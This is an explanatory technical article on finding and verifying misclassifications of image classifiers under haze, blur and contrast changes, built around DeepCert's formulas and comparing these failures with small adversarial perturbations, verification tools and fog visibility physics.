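# Contextually relevant counterexamples for image classifiers: finding, proving and using misclassifications caused by haze, blur and similar conditions

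## What a counterexample to an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, for example one of seven speed-limit signs. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on a large collection of labelled pictures. A network that does well on clear pictures may still fail on hazy, blurred or badly lit ones, and its accuracy on clear pictures is a poor guide to how much haze it can handle. One way to test this is to take a picture that the network classifies correctly, add haze in measured amounts, and look for a version that it misclassifies. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls the misclassified version a contextually relevant counterexample. It disproves the claim that the classifier can handle haze up to a certain strength, and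 it is relevant to the context because the classifier will encounter haze in use.

### Images, scores and margins

An image classifier receives a picture as an array of numbers. A 32-by-32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. After scaling, each number lies between 0 (none of that colour) and 1 (the full amount). The image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and any change to the image, whether a speck of dust or thick fog, moves that point.

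The classifier is a function that takes this array and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. For an image whose correct class is y, the margin is the score of y minus the highest score of any other class. The answer is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. A margin of zero is a tie, which Paterson and colleagues count as a failure, as do Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*.

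Suppose a toy classifier labels images of two grey pixels as either "left brighter" or "right brighter". The score for "left brighter" is the value of the left pixel, and the score for "right brighter" is the value of the right pixel plus 0.1, a small bias of the kind training can produce. For an image with 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right, the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the answer is correct.

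Real networks compute their scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common such function is ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Once we know whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, only multiplication by constants and addition remain, so the scores are linear functions of the pixels. A ReLU network is therefore made up of linear pieces joined at their edges.

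This makes exact reasoning about the network possible, though it takes a lot of computation. A network with K ReLUs has up to 2^K patterns of active and inactive units. Even the small ACAS Xu networks, which give aircraft advice on avoiding collisions and have long served as test cases, each have 300 ReLUs and so up to 2^300 patterns, a number with 91 digits.

### Requirements and the sets behind them

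A counterexample to an image classifier is an image that refutes a precise claim about it. The claim is usually "every image in the set S gets class y", so a counterexample is an image in S that does not get class y. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) uses the word differently, for counterfactual images. These are images that a generator alters until the classifier assigns a different class, so that a person can see what the classification depended on.

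A counterexample must belong to S as well as be misclassified, since a failure outside S refutes nothing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with this requirement in the yearly contest between verification tools. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, to allow for rounding in computer arithmetic. That tolerance slightly enlarged the set, so one tool could prove that no counterexample existed while another submitted one that was accepted. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the original limits exactly.

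The choice of S also decides what kind of counterexample there is to find. Take the two-pixel image again, with its margin of 0.5.

- If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, independently of the other, the worst image in the set is 0.7 and 0.3. Its margin is still 0.3, so no counterexample exists.
- If both pixels must brighten or darken by the same amount, the margin stays at 0.5 throughout, and again no counterexample exists.
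- If both pixels may fade towards white, as they would in a white haze, the set includes the image nine tenths of the way there, with values 0.98 and 0.92. Its margin is −0.04, and it is a counterexample.

The classifier was the same in these cases. Someone who had checked only the small independent changes would have correctly called it safe against those changes around this image, but would have learned nothing about haze.

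The sets used in the 2026 competition vary widely. One benchmark uses every version of a small photograph in which no colour value changes by more than 1/255, a single step in an ordinary image file. Another tests a network with 138 million parameters, and its sets range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A third, built on handwritten digits, uses slanted versions of a digit produced by a second neural network.

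MetaRoom, an indoor robotics benchmark, covers camera shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of a tiny fraction of a degree. Its problems give the verification tool only a lower and an upper limit for each pixel over the whole movement. These limits allow every view the camera could take, but also many combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce. A failure on one of those combinations is a spurious counterexample, because the simplified description allows the input but the engineer did not mean to include it.

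Whoever writes the requirement must also make sure that y is still the right answer for everything in S. Hardly anyone would dispute this for a change of 1/255. With haze, y is right only up to a certain strength, because haze at full strength hides the sign completely.

### Small changes and adversarial examples

Most research on the reliability of classifiers has used sets of small changes. Defining such sets requires a measure of the distance between two images. An Lp norm measures it by raising the absolute difference at each pixel value to the power p, adding the results, and taking the p-th root. With p = 2, this is the Euclidean distance. As p approaches infinity, the result approaches the largest single difference, called the L∞ distance. The hazy two-pixel image above differs from the original by 0.18 on the left and 0.72 on the right, so its L∞ distance is 0.72 and its L2 distance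 is about 0.74. Both are large for pixel values between 0 and 1.

A classifier is locally robust at a given image if it gives every image within some small distance the same class as that image. Under the L∞ distance, these nearby images form a box, in which each of the 3,072 numbers may independently move up or down by up to a fixed radius. Many papers write this radius as ε, the same letter that Paterson and colleagues use for the strength of haze or blur. These are different quantities, so their values can't be compared directly.

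Papers differ on what "the same class" means. Ren and colleagues define local robustness by the class that the network itself gives to the original image, so a network can be perfectly robust around an image it misclassifies. Paterson and colleagues use the correct label instead, so if the classifier already fails on the unaltered image, they record that it tolerates no haze.

Failures of local robustness are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier err. The idea is older than deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to work from 2004 which showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past simple filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for images after using optimisation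 to find a nearly identical but misclassified version of every picture they tried.

Later theory suggests that such neighbours are normal, at least for networks with random weights. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied a broad family of convolutional networks (the type most common in image work) with random weights, and proved that a single, well-aimed step usually flips the answer. For a typical image, that step's length is on the order of the image's L2 length divided by the square root of the number of inputs (about 55 for 3,072 inputs).

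Haze and blur move an image much further than that, and no attacker chooses them.

### Testing and formal verification

Testing is one of two ways to look for a counterexample in a set. The tester picks some images from the set and runs the classifier on them. If any image gets the wrong class, the requirement is false, but if they all pass, an untested image could still be misclassified. How much evidence the passes provide depends heavily on how the tester picked the images. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the network still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as strong brought it down to none. Paterson and colleagues run the classifier on images with chosen amounts of haze or blur and call this test-based verification, although it does not prove that untested images would pass.

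Formal verification covers the whole set S at once by reasoning mathematically about the function that the network computes. A tool called a verifier is given the definition of a counterexample, which is an input in S for which some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. There are three possible outcomes, two of which have names taken from logic.

| Outcome | Meaning | What the engineer has |
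|---|---|---|
| SAT (satisfiable) | An input fits the description | A counterexample |
| UNSAT (unsatisfiable) | No input fits it | A proof that the requirement holds on all of S |
| Timeout | Time ran out first | No answer |

Some tools also stop before the time limit and return "unknown". Terms vary between authors. For example, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses "counterfactual" for the input that a verifier returns with a negative verdict.

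A SAT answer is easier to check than an UNSAT one, because anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. Accepting an UNSAT answer means trusting the verifier, which may have bugs. So when two tools disagree, the competition rules require the one that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a right one earns 10. Ladner and colleagues list a proof for every UNSAT answer as a longer-term goal.

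A complete verifier settles every question if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the whole set, which takes much less computation. A positive bound proves that the requirement holds, but a negative bound leaves the question open because the true minimum may still be positive. In the two-pixel example with independent changes of up to 0.1, the smallest margin is 0.3, so the requirement holds, but a crude method that could guarantee only a margin of at least −0.2 would fail to prove it.

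Incomplete methods exist because complete verification takes a lot of computation. The problem is NP-complete, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), so no known complete method avoids very long running times in the worst case. On deep networks, complete verifiers run out of time and incomplete ones lose too much precision, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Completeness is different from soundness, which means that whatever a verifier declares proved is true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines soundness this way and warns that other authors use the terms differently.

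In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,182 with a counterexample and 1,982 with a proof that none exists. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple tried a standard search for adversarial examples and then an incomplete proof method. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85 per cent of the winner's number, but only 544 proofs, about 27 per cent. The comparison is rough, since SuperSimple got results on fewer benchmarks and 14 of its answers were wrong. Still, it fits the expectation that counterexamples are often easy to find on these problems, and that more sophisticated methods help most in proving that none exists.

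Even good tools sometimes time out. The proposer of one of the benchmarks ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them ended without an answer.

### DeepCert and its four aims

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, Stanford University and Carnegie Mellon University published DeepCert in September 2021 at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. They started from the view that sets of small Lp changes suit only some problems. These sets are useful against deliberate attacks, and where a small change in the numbers corresponds to a physical change, such as a slightly different speed or course of an aircraft. Haze, blur and changes of contrast are usually not small in any Lp norm, so a check limited to small distances does not cover them.

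Paterson and colleagues had four aims. The first was to write each condition as a formula with a perturbation level ε, running from 0 for the unchanged image to 1 for the strongest effect. The second was to measure how a classifier's accuracy falls as ε rises, either by testing, which is fast but approximate, or by formal verification, which is slow but gives guarantees. The third was to generate counterexamples that show engineers how much haze or blur makes a classifier stop working. The fourth was to help engineers choose between classifiers, both for the conditions they expect at the design stage and for those observed once a system is in use. The DeepCert web page also mentions using counterexamples to improve a classifier step by step.

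DeepCert replaces the box of small changes with a different set S. For testing, S contains only the original image with the condition applied at level ε. For formal verification, S contains the images at every level from 0 to ε. Each result applies to one original image, and judging a whole classifier requires many, so Paterson and colleagues ran DeepCert on two public collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour images: seven classes of speed-limit sign from the German Traffic Sign benchmark, and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles.

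## How haze and blur counterexamples differ from adversarial examples

Adversarial examples and haze counterexamples are both altered images that a network misclassifies, but the alterations are very different. The table compares typical cases for 32-by-32 colour images.

| | Adversarial example with a small L∞ change | Haze or blur counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | At most 8/255 per value | Often 0.4 or more per value |
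| Free parameters | 3,072, one per value | One or a few |
| Visible to a person | Usually not | Yes |
| Likely without an attacker | Hardly ever | Yes, wherever the weather or the lens is bad |
| What a failure tells the engineer | Someone who can edit the pixels can flip the answer | Roughly how much haze or blur the network can take |
| Why the label still holds | The change is too small to alter what the picture shows | Haze fades the picture without redrawing it, up to some strength |

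### Size and freedom

Researchers commonly limit L∞ changes on such images to 8/255. The largest L2 change this limit allows is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, when all 3,072 values change by the full amount. On a dark picture whose values are all near 0.2, white haze at half strength raises every value by about 0.4, which is an L2 change of √3,072 × 0.4, or about 22. Under either norm, the hazy picture is about 13 times as far from the original as the limit allows.

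The number of free parameters matters at least as much as the size of the change. Even if each of the image's 3,072 values can only go up or down by exactly 8/255, there are 2^3,072 possible changes, a number with 925 digits. Trying haze at every level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 takes only 1,001 runs of the network.

That freedom is why tiny changes can do so much damage. Take a toy classifier whose margin is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01, chosen at random with equal probability. An attacker who knows the weights can move each value by 8/255 in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If every value is instead brightened by 0.4, the effects of the positive and negative weights mostly cancel, because the sum of the weights is typically only around 0.55 in size. The brightening is about 13 times as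 large as the attacker's change, but it typically moves the margin by about 0.22, less than a quarter as much, and half the time in the safe direction.

An attacker's pattern rarely occurs by accident, because random noise pushes some pixel values in a harmful direction and others in a harmless one. Blur and haze, however, arise under ordinary conditions. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), which tested networks on microscope images of bowel tissue, lists camera defocus and equipment degradation as everyday causes of poor images.

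The two kinds of failure are also useful to an engineer in different ways. A failure at an L∞ distance of 0.002 means that some pattern of tiny changes flips the answer, which matters if an attacker can edit the image, but it doesn't identify any weather, lens or time of day to watch for. A failure at haze level 0.45 comes with a picture that the engineer can compare with photographs from the intended site, and it suggests remedies such as adding hazy pictures to the training data.

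### Why a larger box does not help

The hazy picture lies outside the usual box, and enlarging the box enough to include it also brings in many unwanted images. With a radius of 0.4, the box around any picture whose values all lie between 0.1 and 0.9 contains a plain mid-grey rectangle. An L2 ball of radius 22 has the same problem, because mid-grey is closer than that to almost any photograph. To meet a requirement over such a set, the network would have to recognise a speed limit in a blank image.

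The larger box can also contain real pictures of other things. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes are 0.212 apart in L∞ distance. This is nearly seven times the usual radius of 8/255, so the small box around a training picture contains no training picture of another class. But a box of radius 0.4 around either picture in that pair contains the other, and a classifier could meet the requirement there only by mislabelling a genuine photograph.

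Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a network can meet such a requirement and still misclassify images. One of them edited 50 images of handwritten digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, to make them look like other digits. For 88 per cent of the edited images, at least 70 per cent of the human judges agreed on a new digit. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier that came with a mathematical proof of 87 per cent accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. Its answers matched the judges' for only 12 per cent of the hand-edited digits and 63 per cent of a set of 100 automated edits. The proof was correct, but the requirement was flawed because it counted the old label as right even when the image now showed something else.

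They also argue that a better distance would be hard to build. If a distance always placed a picture closer to others of its class than to any picture of another class, we could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

A smaller radius has the opposite problem, because it excludes changes that leave the object recognisable. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation left the fruit recognisable, while the fourth change turned the picture into one of another class. Since all four changes are the same size, no radius can include the first three and exclude the fourth. Muthukumar and colleagues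 propose measuring direction as well as size, so that a change counts as large if it takes the picture a long way towards training pictures of other classes.

A haze formula avoids the difficulty by fixing how the image can change. Uniform haze at level 0.5 halves the difference between any two pixels but keeps the brighter one brighter, so it can only make a 3 fainter, not draw a 5 over it.

### DeepCert's comparison of two models

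The distinction matters more in practice if the two measures can favour different networks. Paterson and colleagues checked this on two small ReLU networks for speed-limit signs, 1A and 1B, which correctly classify 81.6 and 84.7 per cent of clear test pictures. They took the first 30 test images correctly classified as class 3, the 70 km/h sign. For each image and network, they used a verifier to find the smallest L∞ change and the lowest haze level that each cause an error. They published six of the 30 results.

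| Test image | L∞ threshold, 1A | L∞ threshold, 1B | Haze threshold, 1A | Haze threshold, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

On image 4, model 1B withstands three times the L∞ change that 1A does, but 1A withstands more haze. On image 114, the models tie on L∞, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. On image 52, the printed figures again show 1B ahead on L∞ and 1A ahead on haze, although Paterson and colleagues describe the opposite. In none of the six rows is the same model ahead on both measures.

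This is weak evidence about networks in general because the models are small, all the images show one class of sign, and Paterson and colleagues chose which six results to print. The L∞ figures are also coarse, with only three values spaced 0.004 apart, which is about one brightness step in an image file. Some of the ties might disappear with a finer search, and 1B's advantage on image 4 is only one step.

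Within each model, images with higher L∞ thresholds also tend to have higher haze thresholds. For 1A, the haze thresholds average 0.54 for the two images with an L∞ threshold of 0.002, 0.71 for the two at 0.006 and 0.76 for the two at 0.010. This is probably because any kind of perturbation can easily change the classification of an image with a small margin.

The L∞ threshold is a guaranteed minimum for the haze threshold. Haze at level ε changes no pixel value by more than ε, whatever the colour of the haze, so the hazy image always lies inside the L∞ box of radius ε. If the network classifies every image in that box correctly, haze up to level ε can't cause a misclassification. But this minimum is nearly useless here, because for image 4 on model 1A it guarantees safety only up to a haze level of 0.002, and the real threshold is about 300 times higher. An engineer who treated it as the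 real threshold would conclude that the network fails in almost any haze.

### Attackers who use colour, blur and fog

Some attacks fit neither column of the first table. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes one that shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture but keeps the brightness of each pixel, so a brown horse might turn green. Pixel values can change a lot, but the object keeps its shape and a person still recognises it. The attack tries random values for its two parameters, up to 1,000 times per picture, until the network errs. This search reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, on CIFAR-10 test pictures from 93.6 per cent to 5.7 per cent.

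The first random try, which shifted only the hue, fooled VGG16 on just over 14 per cent of the pictures. Further tries produced the rest of the misclassifications, so even with two parameters, searching for failures finds many more of them.

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, did something similar with motion blur. Their method finds the main object in a photograph, slides the object and the background along separate straight paths, and averages the positions into one blurred picture. It then adjusts the paths and the averaging weights to raise the network's error. On Inception v3, a network for classifying everyday photographs, the success rate grew with the attacker's freedom:

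- Ordinary Gaussian blur, with nothing adjusted, fooled the network on 34.7 per cent of pictures.
- One adjusted motion for the whole picture fooled it on 62.4 per cent.
- Separate motions for object and background fooled it on 65.6 per cent.
- Separate averaging weights for every pixel fooled it on 89.2 per cent, but the pictures looked unnatural, more like added noise than blur.

The comparison is rough because no single number measures the strength of all these blurs. Guo and colleagues also tested whether a real camera could produce the effect. In a driving simulator with 70 parked cars, they calculated a camera path intended to cause misclassification, moved the camera along it and averaged the frames. The resulting pictures fooled Inception v3 in 85.3 per cent of cases, but three other networks in only 10 to 15 per cent. The path was closer to an arbitrary one for those three networks,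 so the lower figures are probably a better guide to the effect of ordinary camera shake of that size.

Fog can be varied in even more ways. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes FogFool, a method for attacking classifiers of satellite and aerial images. FogFool blends the picture with a layer of fog, much as DeepCert does, and the two formulas would agree if the fog were equally thick everywhere. But FogFool starts from a patchy, natural-looking fog pattern and reshapes it step by step, using the network's gradients (how the error responds to each small change in the fog). On one collection of images, it made the network output a wrong class chosen in advance 99.93 per cent of the time. Uniform haze could hardly do that, because it has only one level to adjust. The picture moves along a single line towards white, and the network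 never outputs most of the wrong classes along that line.

Haze and blur counterexamples can't be told apart from adversarial examples by the image alone, so any difference must lie in the search or the purpose. A blurred picture from the simulator doesn't show whether an attacker steered the camera or the road was rough. The published definitions disagree for this reason. Muthukumar and colleagues call a change adversarial if the result is a valid input, keeps its true class and is misclassified, which makes every haze counterexample adversarial. Tramèr and colleagues quote a definition that requires an attacker to have designed the input to fool the network, which excludes all of them. Paterson and colleagues themselves use "adversarial example" at one point for a misclassified hazy image.

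A better way to distinguish the two is by how many images the search could choose from and how much searching it took to find a failure. The purpose of the search matters because it determines which images are included. An attacker needs only one failure, so every extra parameter helps. An engineer wants to know how often the network will fail in use, where the weather doesn't depend on the network's weaknesses. A failure found at the first few haze levels tried is likely to occur on the road too. A failure that requires one particular arrangement of fog patches may never occur by accident, but it is a real weakness if someone has a reason to exploit it.

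### Whether robustness carries over

Engineers can train a network to withstand small L∞ changes, usually through adversarial training, in which they attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. The evidence on whether this also protects against haze and blur is mixed, and most of it is discouraging.

Hosseini and Poovendran ran their colour search on a well-known adversarially trained network. Its accuracy fell from 87.3 to 8.4 per cent, hardly better than the ordinary network's 5.7 per cent. A VGG16 network trained on colour-shifted pictures kept an accuracy of 69.1 per cent.

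The motion-blur results allow a cleaner comparison. Guo and colleagues made pictures to fool Inception v3, then tested them on other networks, some ordinary and some with defences against noise-like attacks. A standard noise-like attack fooled the ordinary networks on 46 to 48 per cent of pictures and the defended ones on only 7 to 21 per cent, so the defences worked against the kind of attack they were built for. The adjusted motion blur fooled the ordinary networks on 30 to 34 per cent and the defended ones on 31 to 49 per cent. Plain Gaussian blur, with no attacker involved, fooled both groups about equally often, so the defences gave no protection against either kind of blur.

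Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) found in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* that adversarial training on small L∞ changes partly protects a classifier against errors on slanted handwritten digits. They used a neural network to generate slanted versions of each digit, and a verifier to prove that the classifier gets every version right up to a certain slant. At the larger of two slants, they could prove this for 62.4 per cent of digits with ordinary training, 73.8 per cent with adversarial training and 86.6 per cent with training on slanted digits. Adversarial training therefore closed a little under half of the gap between ordinary training and training on slanted digits. This result comes from one small network and a simple kind of change.

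More recent work generally treats adversarial robustness and robustness to common corruptions as separate properties. *AR2* (2025), which presents a method for repairing networks that fail on noise, blur and weather effects, lists different benchmarks and remedies for each. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) cites an experiment in which storing networks' weights with fewer bits to save memory made the networks more resistant to adversarial attacks but less resistant to natural corruptions.

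*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tested adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with 19 kinds of corruption. The new method beat standard adversarial training by 0.57 percentage points on average. This result compares adversarially trained networks only with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them gained over ordinary training.

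Protection against one natural condition doesn't necessarily extend to another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), networks with extra training on blurred images improved on new blurred images but barely changed on noisy ones. Extra training on noisy images improved results on noise but barely changed them on blur. Neither kind of training made the networks worse on the other condition. An engineer who expects both blur and noise should therefore train and test for both.

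### Reasons to keep testing small changes

Small L∞ checks are still useful, most clearly for security. An outsider who can alter the image file or feed pictures to the classifier directly will look for the worst pattern available, and good performance in haze offers no protection against that. Wu and colleagues argue for more realistic conditions but still recommend norm-based checks against malicious threats.

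A box also describes sensor noise well. Every camera adds small errors that vary from pixel to pixel, and a box lets each value change independently. If a camera's errors never exceed 3/255, a proof over the box of that radius covers every pattern of noise the camera can produce, and the engineer needs no formula for how the noise arises. The proof may be stricter than necessary, since random noise rarely produces the worst pattern.

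Each set also covers some images that the other misses, but some images fall outside both. A photograph taken in real haze contains some sensor noise, so it lies slightly off the line of images that a haze formula produces, and checking only that line doesn't guarantee how the classifier will label it. A small box around the clear picture doesn't include the photograph either. A set that covers it must allow both haze and a little noise, and the same is true for blur.

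The radius should be based on the relevant noise or attacker, since a larger radius isn't automatically safer. When Tramèr and colleagues trained digit classifiers to withstand increasingly large L∞ changes, the classifiers steadily became more likely to keep the original label after an edit had turned one digit into another. This began at radii below 0.1, well short of the 0.4 at which people relabelled most of the hand-edited digits.

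## Describing the condition as a formula with a strength

To look for a counterexample in haze, an engineer needs a way to make hazy pictures at a chosen strength. The engineer starts with the list of operating conditions, meaning the weather, light, distances and equipment in which the system is supposed to work. A camera that reads speed-limit signs from a moving car will encounter fog, low sun, vibration and a dirty lens, while a camera above a factory belt may only have poor focus or a failing lamp. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses the industry's term, operational design domain, and includes changes in the camera's position and angle.

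Each condition becomes a function that takes a clear picture and a number for the condition's strength, and returns an altered picture. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the general form for changes such as rotation, blur and brightness. The engineer has to choose the function and the range of strengths, and can choose the range sensibly only if the number corresponds to something measurable.

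### DeepCert's three formulas

Paterson and colleagues wrote formulas for haze, contrast and blur. A dark pixel with value 0.3 next to a light one with value 0.8 is enough to show what each formula does.

Haze mixes every pixel with a fixed haze colour C:

x' = (1 − ε)x + εC

In white haze (C = 1) at ε = 0.4, the dark pixel becomes 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58 and the light one becomes 0.88. Both are brighter, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.3. In a colour picture, the formula applies separately to red, green and blue. At the same strength, a strong red of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in a slightly bluish haze of (0.7, 0.75, 0.8) becomes (0.76, 0.36, 0.38), a dull pink. At ε = 1, every pixel has the haze colour.

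The contrast formula is

x' = clip((x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε))

where "clip" turns negative results into 0 and results above 1 into 1. At ε = 0.4, the dark pixel becomes 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and the light one becomes 0.6/0.6 = 1. Mid-grey stays at 0.5. Everything that started at or below 0.2 turns black, and everything at or above 0.8 turns white.

Paterson and colleagues introduce this formula as a model of compressed contrast, which they attribute to fixed-aperture lenses and to scenes with an extreme range of brightness, but the formula stretches contrast. Their description may still fit because the formula also clips values, much as a camera facing both deep shadow and direct sun records the darkest parts as plain black and the brightest as plain white. To imitate a flat, washed-out picture instead, an engineer can use the haze formula with a mid-grey haze, x' = (1 − ε)x + 0.5ε, which is the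 exact inverse of the contrast formula wherever nothing is clipped.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours:

x'(i, j) = Σ α(k, l) · x(i + k, j + l)

The sum runs over a small square around the pixel. The weights α add up to 1 and follow a two-dimensional Gaussian, whose standard deviation σ, in pixels, sets how far the light spreads. Suppose σ is 1 and a sharp vertical edge separates pixels of value 0.3 from pixels of value 0.8. The last dark pixel before the edge takes about 30 per cent of its new value from the light side and rises to 0.45, while the light pixel next to it falls to 0.65. A light line one pixel wide on a dark background fades from 0.8 to 0.5. Blur therefore degrades thin strokes, such as those of the digits on a small picture of a sign, much more than large patches of colour.

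Paterson and colleagues define ε for blur as proportional to σ, but the default settings in the program they released give a σ of about 8.5/(20 − 19.99ε) pixels (Contextual Robustness, *Source code for contextual_robustness.transforms*).

| Blur level ε in the released code | σ in pixels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 1 | Practically an even average over 17 × 17 pixels |

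Even level 0 blurs the picture slightly, since each pixel keeps only about 58 per cent of its value. The first half of the scale adds less than half a pixel to σ, and most of the blurring happens in the last tenth. If the same code produced the published blur results, a level of 0.5 in those results means a mild blur rather than half the maximum. The toolset, Contextual Robustness, accepts any Python function as the perturbation, so an engineer can substitute a version in which σ is proportional to ε.

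### From haze level to visibility

A haze level of 0.6 could be a thin mist or a fog that closes roads, depending on how far away the object is. The physics of fog gives the conversion. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard optical model of daytime fog to add fog to clear photographs of streets. In this model, droplets scatter some of an object's light away before it reaches the camera, and they also scatter daylight towards the camera, which meteorologists call airlight. Every metre of air removes the same fraction of the light that remains, so the fraction arriving from a distance d is

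t = exp(−βd)

where β, the attenuation coefficient, measures the thickness of the fog per metre. The camera receives t times the clear colour plus (1 − t) times the airlight colour. This is DeepCert's haze formula with C as the airlight and

ε = 1 − exp(−βd)

Meteorologists usually report visibility rather than β. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to weather instruments, defines the meteorological optical range as the length of air that reduces a beam of light to 5 per cent of its original strength. CIE's *meteorological optical range*, an entry in the International Commission on Illumination's vocabulary, gives the same definition. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.05 for this range V gives V = ln(20)/β, or roughly 3/β.

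For a sign 50 m away at ε = 0.6, exp(−50β) is 0.4. So β is 0.916/50, or about 0.018 per metre, and the visibility is about 163 m.

The 5 per cent figure is a convention. It is the contrast between a black object at the visibility distance and the sky on the horizon, and people differ in how little contrast they can detect. Koschmieder, who worked out the contrast law in 1924, proposed 2 per cent, which would raise the visibility from 163 m to 213 m. The WMO chapter mentions proposals from 0.77 to 20 per cent, which would put the visibility in the same air anywhere from 266 m down to 88 m. A requirement should therefore state its threshold. Five per cent is the practical choice because visibility sensors use it, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, so an engineer can compare haze levels directly with weather-station records.

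The table gives the haze level for a sign at three distances. The first row is for the thinnest haze that counts as fog, with a visibility of 1 km. The other rows use the three fog strengths in *SynFog* (2024), a collection of computer-generated foggy scenes, and label them with their names in the Chinese national standard.

| Visibility | Sign at 20 m | Sign at 50 m | Sign at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
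| 1,000 m (limit of fog) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 600 m ("heavy") | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 300 m ("thick") | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 150 m ("dense") | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

DeepCert's results are easier to judge when converted to visibility in metres. If the sign in test image 114 was 50 m away, model 1A, with a threshold of 0.451, classifies the image correctly until visibility drops to about 250 m. Model 1B, with a threshold of 0.225, does so only until visibility drops to about 590 m.

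The conversion is approximate because the scattering model describes amounts of light, while cameras brighten the dark tones when they save a picture, a step called gamma correction. Suppose the air replaces 30 per cent of an object's light with white airlight. With a typical gamma of 2.2, a saved pixel value of 0.2 rises to about 0.60, as if ε were 0.49, while a value of 0.8 rises to 0.87, as if ε were 0.33. Real fog therefore tends to affect saved pictures more than the conversion implies, especially in their dark parts. For better accuracy, an engineer can undo the gamma correction, add the haze and then reapply the correction.

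According to the WMO chapter, the link between visibility and attenuation is valid for fog droplets but should be applied more carefully to rain, snow or blowing sand.

### From blur level to speed, exposure and focus

Motion blur appears when an object moves across the sensor while the shutter is open. For motion parallel to the picture, *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives the length of the streak in pixels as

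b = v · e · f / (D · p)

where v is the speed, e the exposure time, f the focal length, D the distance, and p the width of one pixel on the sensor. Take a car passing at 70 km/h, 15 m from a camera with an 8 mm lens, pixels 0.004 mm wide and an exposure of 1/100 second. The car moves 0.194 m during the exposure, and the streak is about 26 pixels long.

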